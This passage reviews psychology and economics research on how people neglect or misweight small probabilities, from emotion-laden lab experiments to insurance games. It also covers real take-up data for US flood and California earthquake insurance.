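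Bodily reactions suggest why this might happen. *The Affect Gap in Risky Choice* (Pachur, Hertwig and Wolkewitz, 2014) cites a 1975 experiment in which people waiting for a shock had much the same heart rate whether its probability was 50% or 100%. Imagining the shock seems to be enough to cause this reaction. But people can still take probability into account in their decisions when it hardly affects their feelings. Sunstein mentions a study of risky investments in which probability affected the prices people would pay but had little effect on how worried they said they were.

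The shock payments also have a less emotional explanation. People can easily work out 1% of $20, but a shock has no obvious dollar value from which to calculate 1%. Those who were unsure how to price the shock may have named a moderate sum at either probability.

In their other well-known experiment, Rottenstreich and Hsee asked 40 people to choose between $50 and a kiss from their favourite film star, rather than name prices. Among those who imagined they would certainly get their choice, 35% took the kiss, compared with 70% of those who imagined having only a 1% chance of getting it. If the weight people give an option depends only on its probability, both options' values are multiplied by the same number in each version, which can't change which is larger. A reversal therefore implies that people weight a chance of a kiss differently from a chance of cash.

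This result did not replicate. Klein and colleagues (2018) put the choice to 7,218 people in *Many Labs 2*, a project that repeated well-known psychology experiments in many laboratories. This time, 51% chose the kiss when it was certain and 47% when it was unlikely. The original difference between the groups was 0.74 standard deviations. In the replication it was −0.08, a very small effect in the opposite direction. The kiss had probably not lost its appeal since 2001, because a larger share of people now chose it when it was certain.

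*Many Labs 2* did not test the shock payments. FORRT's *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* entry, part of an online atlas of replications, lists only one attempt to repeat any of the paper's experiments, a replication of the kiss study. The failed replication is therefore not direct evidence about fear or about how much people will pay to escape something painful. It does weaken the theory behind both experiments, which was meant to cover pleasant as well as unpleasant outcomes. Rottenstreich and Hsee's own summary of their paper bases its case on choices between prizes and does not mention the shock payments.

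### Gruesome cancers and nuclear waste

Sunstein ran an experiment of his own on a more realistic danger. He asked 83 law students at the University of Chicago for the most they would pay to eliminate a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. The students were in four groups. Two groups considered a risk of 1 in 1 million and two a risk of 1 in 100,000. At each level, one group read a plain question and the other read that the cancer was "very gruesome and intensely painful" and ate away at the internal organs. The average answers were:

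| Risk | Plain description | Vivid description |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | $71.25 | $132.95 |
| 1 in 100,000 | $194.44 | $241.30 |
| Increase | 173% | 81% |

Sunstein had predicted that the tenfold difference in risk would matter less to students who read the vivid description. The percentages differed in that direction, but not by a statistically significant amount. He still called the result highly suggestive because it agreed with other findings.

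The dollar amounts are less suggestive of probability neglect. The larger risk raised the average payment by similar amounts, $123 after the plain description and $108 after the vivid one. The percentage increase was smaller for the vivid description mostly because those payments started higher. The vivid wording itself added $62 at the smaller risk and $47 at the larger. This could indicate neglect, since a nastier cancer should raise the payment more when the cancer is more likely. But the overall effect of the wording was not statistically significant either, so there may be no pattern to explain.

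The experiment did establish ordinary insensitivity to probability. Across both descriptions, a tenfold increase in risk roughly doubled the average payment, from $104 to $221, a significant difference. The questionnaire may have contributed to this insensitivity, because students had to tick one of seven amounts, the lowest of which were $0, $25 and $50. Someone willing to pay $100 to remove the larger risk and $10 to remove the smaller one could not choose $10.

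Sunstein and Zeckhauser repeated the experiment at Harvard in 2008 and got a pattern closer to the prediction. After the plain description, the average rose about fourfold, from $59 at the smaller risk to $241 at the larger. After the vivid description, it rose only from $211 to $250. But some of the groups had fewer than 20 students, so a few who ticked "$800 or more" could shift an average a lot.

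Outrage, like fear, could make people less sensitive to probability. Peter Sandman, Neil Weinstein and William Hallman studied outrage by comparing reactions to radiation from nuclear waste and from radon, a natural gas that seeps into basements. Sunstein and Zeckhauser report that people responded the same way to a nuclear waste risk of 1 in 100,000 as to one of 1 in 1 million, but a large difference in probability did affect their responses to radon. When the two risks were equal, people saw the nuclear waste as much more threatening and were more inclined to act against it. Outrage had about the same effect as making the risk 4,000 times greater.

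This last comparison shows that people do react to probability when the difference is big enough, although it is often taken as a sign of how little probability counts. Nuclear waste also differs from radon in ways unrelated to probability neglect. A company or a government put the waste there, and someone who demands action may want the responsible party to clean it up whatever the odds of harm. Nobody is to blame for radon, and the homeowner usually has to pay for the repairs.

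Sandman and his colleagues also tried to calm people down. Stating the probability did little, even when the source was trusted. People responded better when a trusted, neutral source compared the risk with normal background levels, or showed a "risk ladder" that set the risk beside others and marked the level at which people should act. Kunreuther and colleagues give similar advice, although the people they studied had little reason to be outraged. Even with this information, outrage had almost as much effect as a 2,000-fold increase in risk.

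### Distorted weights or ignored probabilities

If emotion does reduce sensitivity to probability, it could do so in two ways. People might still weigh each outcome by its probability but greatly distort the weight, as Rottenstreich and Hsee proposed. Or they might follow a simpler rule that leaves probability out, which is closer to what Sunstein means by neglect. Explaining probabilities better to the public might help in the first case but will not help in the second.

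Pachur and colleagues designed a method for telling these apart. In their first experiment, 40 students in Basel imagined that they were ill and could choose between two equally effective drugs, one of which was certain to cause a side effect such as insomnia. They said how much extra they would pay for the drug without the side effect. After pricing 12 side effects this way, they chose between pairs of drugs that each had some probability of causing a side effect. They also chose between pairs of monetary gambles, in which the experimenters had replaced each side effect with the student's own price for it.

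Suppose a student would pay 20 francs to avoid fever and 25 to avoid insomnia. One drug carries a 15% chance of fever and the other a 10% chance of insomnia. The expected losses are 3 francs and 2.50 francs, so a student who weighs each side effect by its probability should take the drug that may cause insomnia. Under the minimax rule, the student would ignore probability and choose the option whose worst outcome is less bad, which here is the drug that may cause fever.

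Because the money matched each student's own prices, students who treated both kinds of problem alike should have made the same choices in both. The students' choices differed between the two 46% of the time. They chose the option with the better expected value in 61% of the money problems but only 49% of the drug problems. Pachur and colleagues call this difference the affect gap. When they checked which strategy best fitted each person's choices, 73% of people seemed to follow expected value in the money problems, while 76% seemed to follow minimax in the drug problems. Another experiment recorded which information people looked at, and people paid less attention to the probabilities when choosing between drugs.

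This did not rule out distorted weights, because a nearly flat weighting function produces almost the same choices as no weighting at all. When Pachur and colleagues fitted a weighting function to everyone's choices together, it was more distorted for side effects than for money. To tell the explanations apart, Suter, Pachur and Hertwig (2015), in *How Affect Shapes Risky Choice*, gave 82 students 44 problems of each kind, enough to model each person individually. The problems included probabilities as low as 0.3% and as high as 98%, near the steep ends of the weighting function. Changes in probability there should strongly affect the choices of someone who uses such a function but have no effect on someone who follows minimax.

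Prospect theory best described the choices of the large majority of students when they chose between monetary losses. When they chose between side effects, minimax, which ignores probability, was the better fit for a substantially larger share. So some people, but not all, seem to disregard probability when the outcomes are unpleasant enough.

Suter and colleagues also tested whether the problem was that side effects come without numbers. For half the students, they printed the student's own price next to each side effect, as in "fever (15 francs)". Adding the prices made no difference to how often students chose the option with the better expected value. This counts against the idea that people ignore the odds only because they can't do the calculation, although some students may have ignored the printed prices too.

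Suter, Pachur and colleagues (2015), in *The Neural Basis of Risky Choice with Affective Outcomes*, scanned the brains of 23 people as they made similar choices. Some areas were more active in the money problems, and their activity also varied with the weight a person gave each probability. Other research links these areas with calculation. The choices between drugs engaged areas linked with emotional value and personal memories. Most brain areas take part in many kinds of thinking, so these results are only weak evidence of how the participants made their choices.

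In *Does Time Pressure Alter the Affect Gap in Risky Choice?*, Philips, Pachur and colleagues found that hurrying students did not widen the gap between their choices about side effects and their choices about money, and on some measures narrowed it slightly. They were testing the idea that emotion takes up mental capacity and leaves people with too little to weigh probabilities, in which case time pressure should widen the gap. About half of the 153 students, all in Belgium, had to choose as fast as they could. Instead of minimax, the researchers used a very similar rule, which is to take the option whose outcome one has rated as less upsetting. For side effects, 62% of the unhurried students and 61% of the hurried ones fitted this rule. For money, at least 80% of both groups fitted expected value.

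The time pressure was mild. The hurried students took a median of 3 seconds per choice, against nearly 5 for the others, and reported no more stress. Philips and colleagues suggest that people may ignore probability to avoid regretting a bad outcome, or because the upsetting outcome draws their attention, but they say this is speculation. If regret is the reason, people might be choosing to disregard the odds, and more time would not help.

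The most serious doubt about all of these studies is whether the prices matched how bad people found the side effects. In Pachur and colleagues' first experiment, students rated how upset they would be by memory loss at 9.5 out of 10, but rated losing the sum they had named to avoid it at only 7.5. For fatigue the two ratings were 4.1 and 3.0. If the students set their prices too low, especially for the worst side effects, then someone who weighed the probabilities perfectly would still avoid those side effects more often than the matching losses. Low prices could explain part of the gap but not all of it, because the strategy results were very similar when the researchers used the ratings in place of the prices, and because people looked at the probabilities less when choosing between side effects.

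Choosing between two drugs also differs from deciding how much to worry about one danger. Nobody in these experiments could pay too much for safety or ignore a risk altogether, because everyone had to choose one of the drugs. The experiments show that people will accept a more likely mild harm to escape a rarer, worse one. This is more relevant to someone who drives to avoid a plane crash than to whether the public will notice a remote catastrophe at all.

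### Experiments with real consequences

Almost every choice described so far was hypothetical. In *Money does not stink*, von Helversen, Coppin and Scheibehenne (2020) used real smells, including old socks, sweat and feces. Sixty students in Geneva sniffed eight of these smells and said how much they would pay to avoid smelling each one again for a minute. They then chose between gambles on smells and matching gambles on losing money, knowing that the experimenters would pick one decision at random and carry it out.

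The 48 students whose choices the researchers could analyse chose the option with the better expected value in 77% of the money gambles and 69% of the smell gambles. They risked the worse outcome in exchange for a lower probability of it in 72% of the money gambles but only 56% of the smell gambles. They took this risk less often with smells in almost every gamble, which random error alone would not explain. If disgust had only made them careless, their choices should have moved closer to an even split, so they should have taken the risk more often with smells in the gambles where few people took it with money. A fitted weighting function was clearly more distorted for smells.

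However, the function for smells was similar to the one other researchers usually find for money. The function for money was unusual because these students were more sensitive to the probabilities of monetary losses than most people are. Von Helversen and colleagues suggest that their design may have drawn attention to the probabilities because it used only four different outcomes. The comparison within the experiment is still fair, but the students were not strikingly insensitive to the probabilities of smells compared with participants in other studies.

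The few other experiments with real outcomes have had conflicting results. In one, people who could see and smell freshly baked cookies gambled for them as readily at poor odds as at good ones, but a later team failed to replicate this finding. In an experiment with vouchers, the results differed most from those for money when the vouchers were less exciting, the reverse of what the theory predicts. Another experiment found no difference between gambling for juice and for money. Sunstein and Zeckhauser found low sensitivity to probability with real electric shocks, but they had no comparison group.

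The most informative of these experiments are two by Gregory Berns and colleagues, who also gave people real shocks. The curve they estimated matched the one usually found for monetary gambles. They had no money group for comparison, and participants felt the result after each choice, which may have made the shocks less frightening as the session went on. Even so, the curve should have been almost flat if people facing a real shock responded to probability as weakly as the $7 and $10 payments imply, but it was not.

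The experiments therefore support a weaker form of Rottenstreich and Hsee's original claim. Strong feeling about a bad outcome probably makes people less sensitive to its probability, and in imaginary medical choices many people seem to disregard probability entirely. Several experiments support this, but most of the evidence comes from one network of researchers, who used the same list of side effects with European students. The evidence that the effect extends to pleasant outcomes is now poor. The near-total neglect of probability in the shock payments is best treated as a single, unconfirmed result.

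None of this research involved anything close to a catastrophe. The worst thing that happened to a participant was an electric shock or a minute of bad smell, and the worst thing most of them imagined was their own cancer. In the modelling studies that give the best evidence about how people choose, the probabilities were rarely below 1%, and extending those results to rarer events can produce implausible predictions. The curve that fits the shock payments gives a one-in-a-million chance of a shock a weight of about 0.25, which implies that people would pay more than $4 to avoid it. Hardly anyone would pay that much, and most people presumably stop paying anything at some point between 1% and one in a million.

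## Experiments on insuring against rare losses

Researchers have offered people insurance against losses of known probability to find out at what probability they stop paying to avoid a harm. Some participants buy cover against even the rarest loss, often for several times the expected loss, and others won't pay anything. How common each response is varies between experiments.

### The threshold model

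In the threshold model, people ignore a risk if the probability they perceive is no higher than their threshold of concern, which they set unconsciously. Robinson and Botzen (2018), in *The impact of regret and worry on the threshold level of concern*, trace this version of the model to the economist Howard Kunreuther.

Suppose a household owns $300,000, could lose $200,000 of it in a flood, and has a p* of 1 in 200. The table compares the most it would pay for a year's full cover under the threshold model with the most it should pay under expected utility theory. As before, utility rises with the logarithm of wealth. The threshold model doesn't specify what people do above p*, so the table assumes they follow expected utility theory there.

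| Yearly chance of flood | Expected loss | Payment under expected utility | Payment with a threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | $200 | $330 | $0 |
| 1 in 100 | $2,000 | $3,280 | $3,280 |

Below the threshold, price makes no difference. The household would turn down cover against the 1-in-1,000 flood even at $20, a tenth of the expected loss. But if its estimate of the chance of a flood rose from 1 in 250 to 1 in 150, the most it would pay would jump from nothing to about $2,200. Under expected utility, the most it would pay would rise from about $1,300 to the same $2,200.

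People who ignore risks below some threshold may be acting rationally. In *Neglecting Disaster*, Kunreuther and Pauly (2004) assume that people maximize expected utility, but that finding out the true probability of a rare event takes time and effort. Cover against the 1-in-1,000 flood is worth $330 to the household above. If it expects a premium of about $250, insurance would leave it only $80 better off, which may not be worth a day spent on flood maps and policy documents. On this account, the threshold should disappear when someone tells people the probability, as most experimenters do.

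The usual form of prospect theory implies the opposite of a threshold. *Insurance and Probability Weighting Functions* (al-Nowaihi and Dhami, 2009) shows that with the common weighting formulas, people would insure fully against any loss that was rare enough, even at premiums well above the expected loss, because the overweighting grows as the probability shrinks. With Tversky and Kahneman's formula and their estimate for losses, a 1% chance is weighted at about 4 times its actual value, a 1-in-1,000 chance at about 8 times, and a one-in-a-million chance at about 70 times.

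### The urn game of 1977

Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and three colleagues ran laboratory experiments on how people insure and published the results in *Preference for Insuring against Probable Small Losses* (1977). Kunreuther had interviewed homeowners in areas prone to floods and earthquakes and found them reluctant to insure. Slovic's team wanted to study the decision while controlling the probabilities.

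*To Insure or not to Insure?* (Theil, 2000) describes the main game. People imagined drawing a ball from each of six urns, which held 1,000 balls apiece. They lost nothing if they drew a red ball, but lost points if they drew a blue one and had not bought insurance. One urn had a single blue ball, which carried a loss of 1,000 points. At the other extreme, an urn had 250 blue balls, which carried a loss of 4 points each. The expected loss and the premium were both 1 point for every urn. The researchers told people to work out which insurance would leave them with the fewest negative points.

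People bought more insurance against the likely small losses than against the unlikely large ones. Neither of the main theories predicts this. A risk-averse person should buy all six policies at these prices and value the one against the 1,000-point loss most. Prospect theory, with Tversky and Kahneman's estimates of both the weights and the value of losses, implies that the risk from the single blue ball should feel about 3.7 times as bad as paying the premium, while the risk from the 250 blue balls should feel about as bad as paying it.

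Slovic's team discussed two explanations. The first was that a 1-in-1,000 chance might fall below the threshold at which people notice a risk. The second was that each extra point lost hurts less than the one before, so losing 1,000 points feels much less than 250 times as bad as losing 4. Tversky and Kahneman's formula includes some of this effect, but far too little to reverse the prediction.

### Experiments that found the reverse

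Later researchers changed details of the experiment and often got different results. In 1980, Hershey and Schoemaker used money instead of points, and their results differed sharply from those of 1977. In 1994, Loubergé and Outreville suspected that listing the six choices together in order of probability had affected the results. People preferred to insure against the rare large losses when asked about each risk separately and in mixed order. When the questions were grouped, between 40% and 60% bought insurance against each risk, with no clear trend.

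Theil gave 118 students in Vienna a version that stated probabilities as the average number of losses per thousand, the way insurers often do. The losses were sums of money, the questions were grouped, and the premium again equaled the expected loss.

| Chance of loss | Loss in the 1977 game (points) | Loss in Theil's version (money) | Theil's students who insured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 100,000 | 59.8% |
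| 0.5% | 200 | 20,000 | 59.0% |
| 1% | 100 | 10,000 | 57.3% |
| 5% | 20 | 2,000 | 41.9% |
| 10% | 10 | 1,000 | 36.8% |
| 25% | 4 | 400 | 28.2% |

The students insured about twice as often against the rarest loss as against the most likely one. Raising or lowering the premium changed how many students bought insurance but not this pattern.

In 2009, a team of economists ran an experiment in which people could lose real money. Participants first took a quiz on current events and general knowledge, and almost all of them earned $60. They were then shown 18 gambles, one at a time and in different orders, and could buy insurance against the loss in each. Each gamble was a draw from a basket with a stated number of orange and white balls. At the end, the experimenters chose one gamble at random, drew a ball, and deducted any uninsured loss from the quiz earnings. When the expected loss and the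 insurer's mark-up were held constant, people bought more insurance against the less likely, larger losses. The economists concluded that if people underinsure against catastrophes in real life, the low probability can't be the only reason.

Theil pooled his data with results from 1977 and 1994, 491 people in all, and attributed the differences in results to the formats used for probabilities and losses. Grouping the questions seemed to make no difference. Only the 1977 game used points, and only Theil's own version stated probabilities without urns. Each format effect therefore compares one experiment with the rest, and anything else peculiar to that experiment could have caused it. The urns are an unlikely cause, because the 2009 experiment also used balls and still got the reverse of the 1977 result.

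The use of imaginary points is a more likely explanation for the 1977 preference for insuring against small losses. Participants had little reason to fear losing 1,000 of these points, and may have just bought insurance where a blue ball seemed likely to turn up. The preference is therefore poor evidence about how people respond to a threat to their homes.

These results do not rule out the possibility that some people ignore risks below a threshold probability. All of these experiments compared how many people insured against different risks, and a minority with thresholds could be hidden in the totals. Four in ten of Theil's students declined to insure against the rarest loss, although the premium was no higher than the expected loss.

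### Bidding nothing or bidding too much

Asking people how much they would pay for insurance reveals more than offering them a policy at a fixed price. In *Insurance for low-probability hazards*, McClelland, Schulze and Coursey (1993) had people in a laboratory bid for insurance against a $4 loss at probabilities from 1% to 90%, and then against a $40 loss at 1%. For the unlikely loss, the bids over 50 rounds fell into two groups, with some people bidding nothing and others bidding far more than the expected loss.

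The $40 version matters because the high bids could otherwise be due to the small stakes. A 1% chance of losing $4 has an expected cost of 4 cents, so a bid of 25 cents is about six times the expected loss but hardly shows alarm. With $40 at stake, the expected loss is 40 cents, and overbidding by the same multiple costs a couple of dollars. Both losses are still small, and few people would dread either.

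An average doesn't show such a split. If half of a group bid nothing to avoid a 40-cent expected loss and the other half bid $2, the average bid is $1. Someone who saw only the average would conclude that people overweight small probabilities by a factor of 2.5, even though nobody in the group did so.

In *Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters*, Schade, Kunreuther and Koellinger found a similar split with large monetary stakes and very small probabilities. Many people would pay nothing for insurance, and many others would pay surprisingly large amounts. Worry predicted what they paid better than their own estimate of the probability did. Fewer people refused to pay when the experimenters left the probability vague than when they stated it exactly. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that thresholds come from the effort of finding out the odds, since the people who were told the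 exact odds didn't need to make that effort.

### Thresholds among Dutch homeowners

Most participants in the urn experiments were students, who seldom own a house to insure. In 2015 Botzen and colleagues instead asked people in a survey whether they thought the probability of a flood was too low to be concerned about. Those who said yes were less aware of flood risk than the others and expected floods to be less likely and less damaging. But that answer can be sensible for someone who lives on high ground.

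Robinson and Botzen instead measured the threshold through what people said they would pay for insurance. They asked 1,041 Dutch homeowners to imagine owning a €240,000 house in an area that can flood, with no government compensation for uninsured damage. The homeowners stated the most they would pay to insure against €60,000 of damage at each of nine yearly probabilities, rising from 1 in 10,000 to 95%. Robinson and Botzen took the lowest probability at which someone would pay anything as an indication of that person's threshold.

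They set aside 59 people who refused to pay at any probability. Of the remaining 982, 79.7% would pay something at 1 in 10,000. Another 13.3% started to pay at 1 in 1,000, and 3.8% at 1 in 100. The household with a p* of 1 in 200 would belong to this last group, so its threshold is unusually high compared with those of the Dutch respondents.

The method probably makes thresholds look rarer than they are. Homeowners could offer as little as €1, and someone who offers €1 just after a researcher has described a flood may otherwise never think about floods. The answers were also noisy, as nearly half of the 982 people at least once offered less for cover against a more likely flood than against a less likely one. But giving people a chance of being paid according to their answers made no difference to the thresholds.

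People who worried more about flooding at their current home, or who expected to regret being uninsured if a flood came, tended to start paying at lower probabilities. Neither feeling was related to the most people would pay at any of the nine probabilities. Worry therefore seems to affect whether people take a risk seriously, but not how much they pay once they do. More educated people were willing to pay more, but they did not start paying at lower probabilities.

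These relations are weak, though. Worry and expected regret together accounted for about 2% of the variation in thresholds, and about 4% after Robinson and Botzen removed the people with inconsistent answers. The direction of cause is also uncertain, because participants answered the questions about feelings last. Someone who had just refused insurance nine times might play down any regret to seem consistent.

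### The hurricane game

Homeowners decide every year whether to buy insurance, usually after a year without a loss. Kunreuther and Pauly (2015), in *Insurance Decision-Making for Rare Events*, simulated this with a ten-period game in which 1,346 Florida adults chose whether to insure an imaginary $100,000 house. Each period had a 1-in-25 chance of a hurricane that would do $50,000 of damage, an expected loss of $2,000. The players knew that the probability and the damage would stay the same. A third of the players could insure for $1,600 a period, a third for $2,000 and a third for $2,400.

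Since nothing changed between periods, expected utility implies that a player should make the same decision all ten times. Anyone averse to risk should always insure at the two lower premiums. The results were:

| Premium | Always insured | Never insured | Switched at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,600 | 64.9% | 7.5% | 27.6% |
| $2,000 | 58.6% | 9.8% | 31.6% |
| $2,400 | 56.7% | 9.3% | 34.0% |
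| All players | 60.1% | 8.9% | 31.1% |

About 63% of players behaved consistently with expected utility, including those who never insured at the highest premium. Some may have had other reasons, such as insuring every time for peace of mind or never insuring because 4% was below their threshold.

Kunreuther and Pauly arranged for a third of the players to suffer a hurricane in period 2, a third in period 8, and the rest not at all. Of the uninsured players hit in period 8, 37% bought insurance for the next period, compared with 22% of uninsured players who were not hit. After the period 2 hurricane, the difference was smaller and not statistically significant.

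Unhappiness seems to explain much of the reaction in period 8. After each period, players rated on a five-point scale how they felt about their insurance decision. Among uninsured players hit in period 8, those who felt worse were more likely to buy insurance. Once the analysis included this rating, the hurricane no longer helped predict who would buy. The rating did not predict buying after period 2.

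People who had never bought insurance rarely started after a loss. Only 4 of the 33 players who had never bought it and lost $50,000 in period 8 bought insurance for period 9. Of the 40 uninsured players hit in period 8 who had bought insurance earlier, 23 bought it again. Those who had never bought it also felt less bad about the loss, perhaps because they had knowingly accepted the risk. If they had been ignoring the possibility of a hurricane, the damage would probably have shocked them more.

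Few insured players dropped their insurance after a period without a hurricane. About 5% dropped it after periods 2 and 8, and the rate was similar whether or not a hurricane had struck. This contrasts with the common account in which homeowners pay premiums for some years, decide they have wasted their money and cancel. But the ten periods took only minutes to play, and a 4% chance is high for a catastrophe.

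### Learning from uneventful years

Players in the hurricane game knew the odds. People who learn the odds from experience tend to underweight rare events, whereas those who read the odds tend to overweight them. Psychologists call this the description–experience gap.

Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, demonstrated the gap with 100 students in Haifa. Half read descriptions of gambles. The others saw two unlabelled buttons and could press each as often as they liked to see its outcomes before choosing one to play for real.

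One of the six problems resembles an insurance decision. Students chose between losing 3 points for certain, like paying a premium, and a 10% chance of losing 32. The certain loss was chosen by 64% of the students who read the odds and 28% of those who learned about the gamble by pressing buttons. In all six problems, the two groups differed in the direction expected if people underweight rare events when they learn from experience, and five of the differences were statistically significant.

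Much of the gap arises because people draw too few samples. The students pressed the buttons a median of 15 times per problem, or about seven times per button. Someone who draws seven times from a gamble with a 10% chance of a loss has a 48% chance of never seeing the loss. Across the problems, 78% of students saw the rare event less often than its true probability implied. When the rare event was bad, 92% of these students chose the option with that risk, compared with 50% of those who had seen it at least as often as expected. Hertwig and colleagues also examined whether students gave too much weight to their latest draws.

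The same arithmetic applies to floods. Suppose many families live for 20 years beside a river with a 1% yearly chance of flooding. About 82% of them will never see a flood. The other 18% will see at least one, and anyone judging from that record alone would put the yearly chance at 5% or more. Experience therefore leads most families to underestimate the risk and the rest to greatly overestimate it. If families insure only against risks they judge to be above some threshold, the majority could go uninsured without any of them having reasoned badly about what they had seen.

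The experiment differs, however, from the decision facing homeowners on a flood plain. Hertwig and colleagues counted any event with a probability of up to 20% as rare, and the rarest they used had a probability of 2.5%. The participants who pressed buttons also had no description of the odds to consult. Homeowners may have both a flood map and their own memories, and it matters a good deal which they trust.

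### Stating the risk over a longer period

If people ignore a yearly chance because it falls below their threshold, stating the chance over a longer period might raise it above that threshold. With a 1% chance of a flood each year, the chance of going 30 years without one is 0.99^30, or about 74%. A homeowner with a 30-year mortgage therefore faces about a 26% chance of at least one flood.

Chaudhry, Hand and Kunreuther (2020), in *Broad Bracketing for Low Probability Events*, tested whether stating a risk over a longer period changes what people buy. In their first five experiments, people decided 15 times whether to pay a small sum or risk a large loss, and learned after each decision whether the loss had occurred. Some people read that the chance of a loss was 1% in each round, and others that the chance of at least one loss in 30 rounds was 26%. About one participant in 100 received real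 money, up to $95, based on their choices.

More people bought insurance when they saw the 30-year figure instead of the yearly one. In a version about flood insurance with 2,076 people, about 62% of those who saw the yearly figure insured in the first round, and the 30-year figure raised this by 15 percentage points. In an abstract version that didn't mention floods, the increase was 12 points. The effect generally persisted through the 15 rounds. Chaudhry and colleagues had not assumed it would, because earlier researchers had found that people come to rely on their own experience and ignore the odds they were told.

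Describing flood risk over a longer time frame had less effect on the people such a message would be meant for. In 12 flood-prone American counties, it raised insurance purchases by only 6 percentage points. There was less room for improvement, since 72% of these participants already bought insurance when they saw the yearly figure. After a flood in the game, the effect disappeared in the next round, possibly because insured people tended to think another flood was unlikely so soon.

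Thirty years was longer than necessary. When 1,081 people saw the chance of a flood over 1, 5, 10, 30 or 200 years, all of the longer periods raised insurance purchases by 14 to 17 points compared with the yearly figure, with no reliable difference between them. Five years, over which the chance is only 5%, worked about as well as 200 years, over which it is 87%. A drawback of the shorter periods was that some people who had seen the five-year figure seemed to think they were safe after five rounds without a flood, and purchases dipped in the next round.

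A further experiment with 2,303 people varied the probability of a loss and the length of the period separately. A higher probability increased buying, but only half as much when it applied to 200 years as when it applied to 10, so people paid some attention to the period, though not nearly enough. For probabilities below 50%, they behaved much the same for both periods, even though the yearly risks were very different. A 26% chance over 10 years means a yearly chance of about 3%, which is 20 times the 0.15% or so for the same chance over 200 years.

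So the remedy may work partly because people are insensitive to probability, and an insurer could use it to sell a bad policy as easily as a good one. In one experiment, Chaudhry and colleagues raised the premium to almost three times the expected loss. Fewer people bought the insurance, but the longer time frame increased buying by as much as it had at the fair price. Showing both the yearly and 30-year figures is more candid. It led to slightly more buying than the yearly figure alone and slightly less than the 30-year figure alone, but these differences were only 2 or 3 points and depended on how the researchers analysed the data.

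Insurers could also try to exceed the threshold by bundling several rare risks into one policy, which raises the chance of some loss. In *Insuring against catastrophic risks*, Kunreuther, Botzen and colleagues recommend considering both bundling and a longer time frame. The evidence for bundling is thin. Slovic's team found in 1977 that it increased demand for insurance, but Schoemaker and Kunreuther found the opposite in 1979.

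Stating the odds over a longer period can do little to make people take the very rarest events more seriously. A yearly chance of 1 in 100,000 is still about 0.03% over 30 years, which many people would dismiss as readily as the yearly figure. The evidence is limited even for ordinary floods, because all six experiments took place online, with the odds on the screen and nothing else competing for the participants' money. Chaudhry and colleagues left it to later researchers to test whether restating the odds leads people to buy insurance when they have to pay for it from their own income.

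## Records of flood and earthquake insurance

Insurance records in the United States show low take-up of both flood and earthquake coverage, but the rate depends heavily on which households count as exposed.

### How many households have cover

Ordinary American home insurance excludes floods. Most people who buy flood insurance get it from the National Flood Insurance Program, a federal scheme created in 1968. It had 4.55 million policies in May 2026, and private companies had written another 643,467, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FEMA Review Council Recommendations for the National Flood Insurance Program* (2026). The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which runs the program, estimates that about 4% of homeowners have flood insurance.

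That 4% is a share of all homeowners, including those who live on hilltops. In *Measuring flood underinsurance in the USA*, Amornsiripanitch, Biswas and colleagues (2025) narrowed the count to homes at risk by combining federal policy records with a model of each single-family home's expected annual flood damage. In the table, a high-risk zone is an area where the yearly chance of a flood is 1% or more according to FEMA's maps.

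| Single-family homes | Number | Share with federal flood cover |
|---|---|---|
| All | 92.3 million | 3.7% |
| Some expected damage, inside high-risk zones | 1.75 million | 59.5% |
| Some expected damage, outside high-risk zones | 4.24 million | 22.0% |
| Premium no higher than expected damage, inside high-risk zones | 0.74 million | 68.7% |
| Premium no higher than expected damage, outside high-risk zones | 1.43 million | 25.2% |

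A risk-averse household should want full insurance whenever the premium is no higher than the expected damage. Yet 31% of homes that met this condition inside the high-risk zones, and 75% of those outside, had no federal insurance. The true shares are probably higher, because the policy records did not include addresses and the researchers assumed that the riskiest homes in each area had the most insurance.

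The Congressional Budget Office used the same company's flood data but counted a property as at risk if it had at least a 1% yearly chance of a foot or more of water. MortgagePoint's *Examining the State of Flood Insurance* (2024) reports that about 92% of these properties had no federal flood policy in May 2023.

After Hurricane Harvey flooded parts of Texas in 2017, FEMA estimated that only 17% of the worst-affected residents had flood insurance (cited by Chaudhry and colleagues). *Closing the Flood Insurance Gap* (Congressional Research Service, 2024) reports average take-up of 10% for all properties in the Texas counties where households could apply for federal aid, and 21% for those in high-risk zones. After Hurricane Helene in 2024, early estimates put take-up at 21% in the affected coastal counties and perhaps 1% to 2% or less inland.

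California requires insurers to offer earthquake cover to anyone who buys home insurance, but the buyer can decline it. According to the California Department of Insurance's *Earthquake Premium and Policy Count Data Call*, 15.2% of homeowners' policies came with earthquake cover in 2025, as did 12.5% of all residential policies, which include those of renters and condominium owners. Homeowners who bought it paid an average of $1,440 a year.

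### Take-up after a disaster

Justin Gallagher's 2014 study of US flood policies found that insurance take-up rises right after a flood and then slowly declines, according to the National Academies' *The Insurance Purchase Decision*. This pattern fits the idea that people judge the risk by their own experience. Chaudhry and colleagues think judging risk this way helps explain why so few people prepare, and they cite Kunreuther's 1978 field survey of homeowners among the evidence.

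Individual policies do not last long either. The National Academies describe a study of the 841,000 federal flood policies that people took out in 2001. After one year 73% were still in force, after two years 49%, and in 2009 only 20%. After the second year the loss slowed to an average of about 14% a year, still well above the 5% or so of players who dropped their insurance after a quiet period in Kunreuther and Pauly's hurricane game. Moving house explains only part of the loss, because the typical policy lasted two to four years and the typical stay in a home was five to six.

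Insurance coverage can stay higher for years after an earthquake. In the California counties affected by the 1989 Loma Prieta earthquake, surveys found that 22.4% of owner-occupied homes had earthquake insurance just before the earthquake and 36.6% had it four years later.

Earthquake insurance coverage in California fell after the Northridge earthquake, which struck the Los Angeles area in January 1994. Nearly 33% of Californians with residential insurance had earthquake cover at the time, but only 10.8% did by the end of 2016, according to state figures in the Los Angeles Times (2017). In the Los Angeles area, the share fell from about 40% in 1994 to 16% twenty years later, according to the California Earthquake Authority's *More Californians risk financial catastrophe 20 years after Northridge earthquake*. Among homeowners statewide, it fell from 30% in 1996 to about 12% by 2008. In PropertyCasualty360's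 *Fewer Quake Insurance Takers in California* (2008), an insurance industry body attributed the decline to people no longer seeing the need for cover after 14 years without a big earthquake.

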